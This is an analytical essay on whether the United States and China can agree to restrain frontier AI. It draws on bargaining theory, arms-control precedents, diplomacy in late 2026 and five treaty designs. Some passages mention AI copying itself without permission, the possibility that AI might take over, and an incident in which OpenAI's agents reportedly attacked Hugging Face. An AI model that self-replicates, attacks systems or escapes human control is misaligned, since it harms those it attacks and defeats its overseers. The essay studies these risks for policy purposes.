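Coordinating on AI is easier than in this example in one way, because only two states lead the field. Each knows that the other will respond to what it does, and smaller free riders matter little until they approach the frontier. It is harder in another way, because nobody knows how capable an AI system has to be before people lose control of it. Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested the effect of such uncertainty in 2012, in experiments where groups had to contribute enough money to avert a shared disaster. Groups that knew exactly how much they needed usually raised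 it, whereas groups that knew only a range failed.

### Agreement abroad and at home

Barrett's model treats each state as a single player, whereas Putnam's 1988 two-level game includes the domestic groups that must accept an agreement. Putnam called the range of agreements these groups would accept a "win-set". Two governments can reach an agreement only if their win-sets overlap.

Suppose American senators would reject any AI treaty with fewer than 12 inspections a year because they expect cheating, and Chinese security officials would reject any with more than 20 because they fear theft. Any number from 12 to 20 would satisfy both groups. If the senators raise their minimum to 24, no treaty is possible, even if both presidents would sign one with 15.

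The US Constitution is a serious obstacle because it requires two-thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty. In 1997 the Senate voted 95–0 against joining any climate treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy. The Clinton administration signed the Kyoto Protocol the next year anyway, but never asked the Senate to approve it. A president can avoid the Senate by making an executive agreement, but the next president can cancel it. Donald Trump withdrew from Barack Obama's nuclear deal with Iran less than three years after it was made. An AI agreement would need to outlast both Trump and Xi, but according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, Trump told Xi in November that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge of things".

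Trump's position at home has become harder since the midterm elections. Guo Shan of Hutong Research told CNA that Trump now has less room to deliver what he promises. She also said that the Chinese see a fight inside his administration and don't know whom to talk to. Bessent wants tighter limits on chip sales than Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick does. A bill in Congress, the MATCH Act, would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China.

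The elections may have made it easier for Trump to offer China a slowdown in American AI development, since many Democrats want stricter rules for AI companies, but harder for him to offer chips. A deal that included both might fail in Washington even if it satisfied China.

Xi does not have a Senate to persuade, but he does have to manage the party and the armed forces. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* reports that he wants stable relations with Washington before a leadership congress in 2027, while purges continue at the top of the party. His wish for stability favours talks, but Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI so they can make decisions faster than their adversaries. Officers who want faster decisions have reason to resist a strict rule on human control, and outsiders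 can hardly tell how much influence those officers have.

Domestic groups can also make an agreement possible. In 1986 DuPont, the largest producer of the CFC gases that damage the ozone layer, stopped opposing international limits on them. It was well placed to sell the replacements, and a worldwide rule would bind its competitors too. The American AI developers that now ask for legislation could have a similar influence. To get an agreement accepted, governments may therefore need support from the same companies that pass the problem of restraint up to them.

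### Four precedents

| Treaty | Parties | Verification | Substitutes | Gain from cheating | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol on ozone (1987) | 198 | National reports, air measurements | Other chemicals | Small | Members phased out nearly all the listed chemicals |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | About 190 | Inspections by the UN's nuclear agency | Protection by a nuclear ally, civilian nuclear power | Large | Nine nuclear states today |
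| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Nearly 190 | None | Nuclear and conventional weapons | Uncertain, but tempting | The Soviet Union cheated on a vast scale |
| INF Treaty on medium-range missiles (1987) | 2 at first | On-site inspections for 13 years | Missiles on ships and aircraft | Moderate | The parties destroyed 2,692 missiles; the treaty ended in 2019 |

The Montreal Protocol used all of Barrett's tools. It came into force once 11 countries accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the listed chemicals had ratified it, and it banned trade in those chemicals with countries that hadn't joined. In 1990 its members set up a fund for poorer countries, with $160 million for the first three years and another $80 million if China and India joined, which they soon did. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas were rising. They traced much of the increase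 to eastern China, and the emissions then fell.

But the most important country, the United States, hardly needed persuading. American officials estimated that cutting CFCs would cost it about $21 billion and bring benefits of more than $1.3 trillion, mostly by preventing skin cancer, even if no other country followed. It faced no dilemma because the cuts were already in its own interest. The treaty's penalties and payments brought in hesitant countries, but they did not have to win over a leading power that wanted to race.

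The Non-Proliferation Treaty did better than many people expected. In 1963, John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. But the treaty let the five states that had already tested a bomb keep theirs, and obliged them only to negotiate about disarmament in good faith. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea left in 2003. An AI treaty on this pattern would suit Washington and Beijing, since it would stop others from catching up, but it would not slow either of them down.

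The Biological Weapons Convention shows that wide membership is weak evidence of compliance. The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's three official depositaries, yet after signing it expanded its secret weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and the Russian government admitted the real cause only in 1992. Some people in the programme believed that the Americans were cheating as well. Inspections might have exposed the Soviet breach and shown Soviet officials that their suspicion was wrong.

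The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty is the most encouraging precedent for an agreement between two hostile powers. American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's bases and kept a permanent watch outside a missile factory in each country. No major breach is known from the years of inspection, which ended in 2001. The United States later accused Russia of testing a banned missile from about 2008. It cited those tests when it withdrew in 2019, but American officials also complained that China, which had never joined, was free to build such missiles. An AI treaty between the United States and China could fail in the same way if a third country caught up.

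### Is AI harder on every count?

Dasdan compares AI with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons on eight dimensions and concludes that coordination is hardest for AI on all eight. He compares types of weapon rather than treaties, so past treaties offer a way to test his conclusion.

| Dimension | Dasdan's view of AI | Does the claim hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic value | Extreme, both military and economic | Yes |
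| Separating civilian from military use | Impossible | Against nuclear weapons, but hardly against biological ones |
| Verification | AI is unobservable software | Not against biological weapons |
| Cost to reputation | Low, because leading in AI brings prestige | Mostly, but opinion is changing |
| Barriers to entry | Low | Not at the frontier today |
| Substitutes | None | It depends on what a treaty bans |
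| Time available | Years instead of decades | Probably |
| Overlap of economic and military motives | Complete | Yes, but this largely repeats the first row |

Dasdan's comparison is weakest on biological weapons, which he calls observable because they need physical facilities. The Soviet programme had many such facilities, but the treaty gave no inspectors the right to visit them, and some could pass for civilian laboratories because the same equipment can produce a vaccine or a weapon. A frontier training run, by contrast, needs a data centre large enough to find by satellite, although satellite images can't show what its chips are computing.

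On barriers to entry, he puts the cost of frontier development at hundreds of millions of dollars. Anthropic has committed about a thousand times that to chips and servers. Still, he is right that the barrier to reaching any given level of ability falls quickly as methods become more efficient, so developers content to be a few years behind the leaders face low barriers.

Whether AI has substitutes depends on what the treaty restricts. A ban on all AI would leave no substitute, but under a limit on systems far more capable than today's, hospitals, companies and armies could still use today's systems.

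A better argument against an agreement is the time it would take. Dasdan counts 68 years of effort to control chemical weapons and 26 for nuclear ones, and there is unlikely to be that much time with AI. Governments have sometimes moved much faster, though. They agreed on the Montreal Protocol 28 months after scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer.

His strongest point is that AI has great economic as well as military value. CFCs were a small business, and nobody expected biological weapons to make a country rich. But he counts this point twice, and his eight dimensions leave out two that favour an agreement: only two states have to agree at first, and the technology may endanger whoever builds it, since AI, unlike a bomb, might take over. AI therefore looks like a hard case for a treaty, but not the hardest on every count.

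### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

| Process | Latest step | Subject | Does it limit pace? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue | Agreed in September | Risks, benefits, testing methods | No |
| US–China incident channel | Agreed in September, not yet operating in late November | Warnings about serious incidents | No |
| Shenzhen understanding | 19 November | Humans in major military decisions | No |
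| US–China "joint guardrails" | Announced by Trump on 20 November | Unspecified | Unknown |
| Manchester Compact | Proposed by Britain on 30 November | Human control, openness, independent checks, public benefit | Not directly |
| UN framework | Proposed at a summit in Barbados | Common methods for managing risk | No |

The White House announced a US-China dialogue on super intelligence and a channel for incidents after Xi's state visit in September. According to its fact sheet, quoted by Stan (2026) in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, the dialogue is meant for exchanging views on risks and benefits. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it was unclear which incidents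 would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other.

The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports a speech on 10 November in which Bessent said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. He also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. Common tests would be useful in any later agreement to stop development at a certain level of capability, but he didn't propose such an agreement.

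Nine days later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Bessent's account, not a written statement, is the source for their understanding that a human must be involved in major military decisions. The Chinese version is more general. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi wanted both countries to always keep AI under human control, and does not mention a military rule. volny.centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, asks whether a commander would have to confirm every strike or only approve an operation as a whole. It also notes that Xi and Joe Biden agreed in November 2024 that people must decide on any use of nuclear weapons. The new understanding covers more kinds of decision, but neither government has explained how it would work or who would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and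 Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

None of this was meant to slow anyone down. Bessent said American companies had to keep their lead, The Straits Times reports. Trump told other leaders at the summit that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". The next day, however, he announced that he and Xi would set up joint guardrails because super intelligence, his name for AI, "may be too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that Trump did not say what the guardrails would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them. He and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

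Britain wants to go further. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails: people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should be open about risks, independent experts should check their work, and AI should serve the public good (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). None of these mentions speed. But if governments made human control a firm condition, they would have to hold back any model that failed it, so the compact could limit the pace of development indirectly.

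Burnham hopes the G20 will sign the compact in November 2027, at the end of Britain's year as chair, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that he has said waiting until then would be too slow. He also needs the United States, which has asked the G20 not to govern AI, according to Stan.

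The UN process includes far more countries and requires less of them. In July, a scientific panel published a preliminary report, days before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. Secretary-General António Guterres, whose term ends in December, later used a summit in Barbados to call for a common framework for managing AI risks. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* reports that he wants it by next year, with independent oversight. Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi* reports that the summit was not meant to produce a treaty or binding rules. Countries would adapt shared methods to their own systems.

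One idea from Barbados resembles Barrett's tools. In a video message, French President Emmanuel Macron said access to markets should depend on accepting the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security. A developer that cares about European customers would then have a reason to accept them even if its own government did not. dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reports that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the call.

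### Five designs

#### Narrow bans first

More than 200 prominent scientists, politicians and others signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines in September 2025. They wanted governments to agree by the end of 2026 on a few things AI must never do, such as control nuclear weapons or copy itself without permission. Supporters of narrow bans expect rivals to accept them more easily than a general slowdown, because the rivals would give up less. Chatham House, though otherwise pessimistic, also thinks limited coordination is possible in narrow domains.

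Such bans are most likely to fail at the level of states, because armies can hide how they use software. The main objection to these bans is that they don't restrain the wider race. After the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the air, under water and in space in 1963, the two superpowers continued testing underground and carried out most of their tests after the ban. The usual reply is that small agreements build the trust and habits that larger ones need. The test ban came two months after the agreement to set up the Moscow–Washington hotline, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty followed five years later. The Shenzhen understanding is therefore worth having, but only if someone writes it down and builds on it.

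#### A speed limit on self-improvement

Amodei has proposed waiting 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one, and this wait could become an international rule. The *Pacing the Frontier* letter asks for tools that would make limits of this kind possible. Such a limit would let both countries keep advancing and selling AI, so they would give up much less than they would under a halt.

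This design could fail inside companies, where staff might use a new model for forbidden research and record it as something else. A rival state could hardly detect this. A short wait limits what a cheat can gain from each generation of models, but the gains add up. If each generation takes six months to build and the rule adds three, a cheat can complete three generations in 18 months while an honest rival completes two. Inspectors would have to catch a cheat within the first generation or so, and would probably need to work inside the rival's companies to do it.

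#### A coalition that others join

Under this design, willing countries agree on rules first and make membership attractive. Amodei wants democracies to coordinate before they approach authoritarian governments. Robert Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023 that countries certify one another's AI regulation and refuse imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries. This would work like the trade penalties in the ten-state example, where the treaty grows by itself once it has enough members.

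An agreement could fail at the level of states if the important ones stay out. Critics object that a coalition without China is just one side of the race with safety rules. Supporters can answer that the coalition would be open to China, and that its members control the machines and materials needed for the best chips. But China is already under chip controls and is building its own chip industry, so a threat to withhold chips has less force than it would have had ten years ago. A more basic problem is that the United States doesn't currently want to join either.

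#### A full halt

MIRI's draft treaty would stop the development of superintelligence until people know how to build it safely. Some American politicians want to start with domestic legislation. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, has called for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, and said this "can't wait until 2027", according to VOA.

A halt could fail in domestic politics before any foreign rival had a chance to cheat, because companies have promised suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars on the assumption that AI will keep improving, and millions of people own shares in those companies. The main objection to a halt between states is that the temptation to cheat grows with time, because everyone else has stopped, better methods make a secret project cheaper every year, and there is no agreed end. MIRI replies that a state gains nothing by winning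 a race to build something that kills everyone. If both governments believed this, neither would want to cheat. Whether governments share MIRI's fears would therefore determine whether a halt is the most stable form of agreement or one of the least stable.

#### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

The last design needs no treaty, so it avoids Putnam's problem of getting a legislature to approve one. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, calls it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state tried to dominate the others with AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, first through spies and cyberattacks and if necessary by bombing data centres. Because each state would expect this, none would make the attempt.

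The threat of sabotage could fail to deter rival states, because a government rarely knows how close its rival is to a breakthrough. It might attack too late, or attack an ordinary data centre and start a war. Sabotage may also achieve little. The Stuxnet computer virus destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran soon had more than before. Hendrycks and his co-authors reply that states would consider sabotage anyway, and that clear warnings and data centres far from cities would make it less dangerous. They are probably right that the threat exists without anyone's agreement. But a threat works best when both sides know exactly what would trigger it, and states would have to negotiate to settle that. Wang no longer seems to rely on rivalry to keep AI safe. In an essay on 22 November, he called on researchers to depart from the "default path".

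### Does agreement need a disaster?

Chatham House argues that rapid progress may become possible only when the harm from doing nothing is too great. It cites the Chernobyl accident, which led to new nuclear safety norms, and the 2008 financial crisis, which led to stricter rules for banks. Experts had understood both risks beforehand, but political resistance collapsed only afterwards. Similarly, Liao told VOA that he expects fatal mistakes with military AI to recur until a catastrophic one makes everybody reconsider.

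The precedents only partly support this. The ozone hole was an alarming discovery, but governments acted before it caused a catastrophe. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 helped bring about the hotline and the test ban, although nobody had fired a nuclear weapon, so a frightening near miss can be enough to make governments act. AI has arguably had one already, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and the results so far are pauses, a voluntary accord and some bills.

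A disaster does not always lead to an agreement. The anthrax leak in Sverdlovsk killed dozens of people, but the Soviet government lied about the cause, so the programme responsible continued. After an AI disaster, each state might blame the other and speed up its own work. A disaster severe enough to convince everyone might also leave nobody able to act. The UN panel warns that it may be too late by the time the evidence is clear, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

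Chatham House doesn't recommend waiting for a crisis. It says that crises often produce rules but don't reliably produce good ones, and that the quality depends on what people have prepared. After Chernobyl, governments took only five months to adopt a convention requiring them to warn one another about nuclear accidents, partly because the UN's nuclear agency had published guidelines on the subject the year before.
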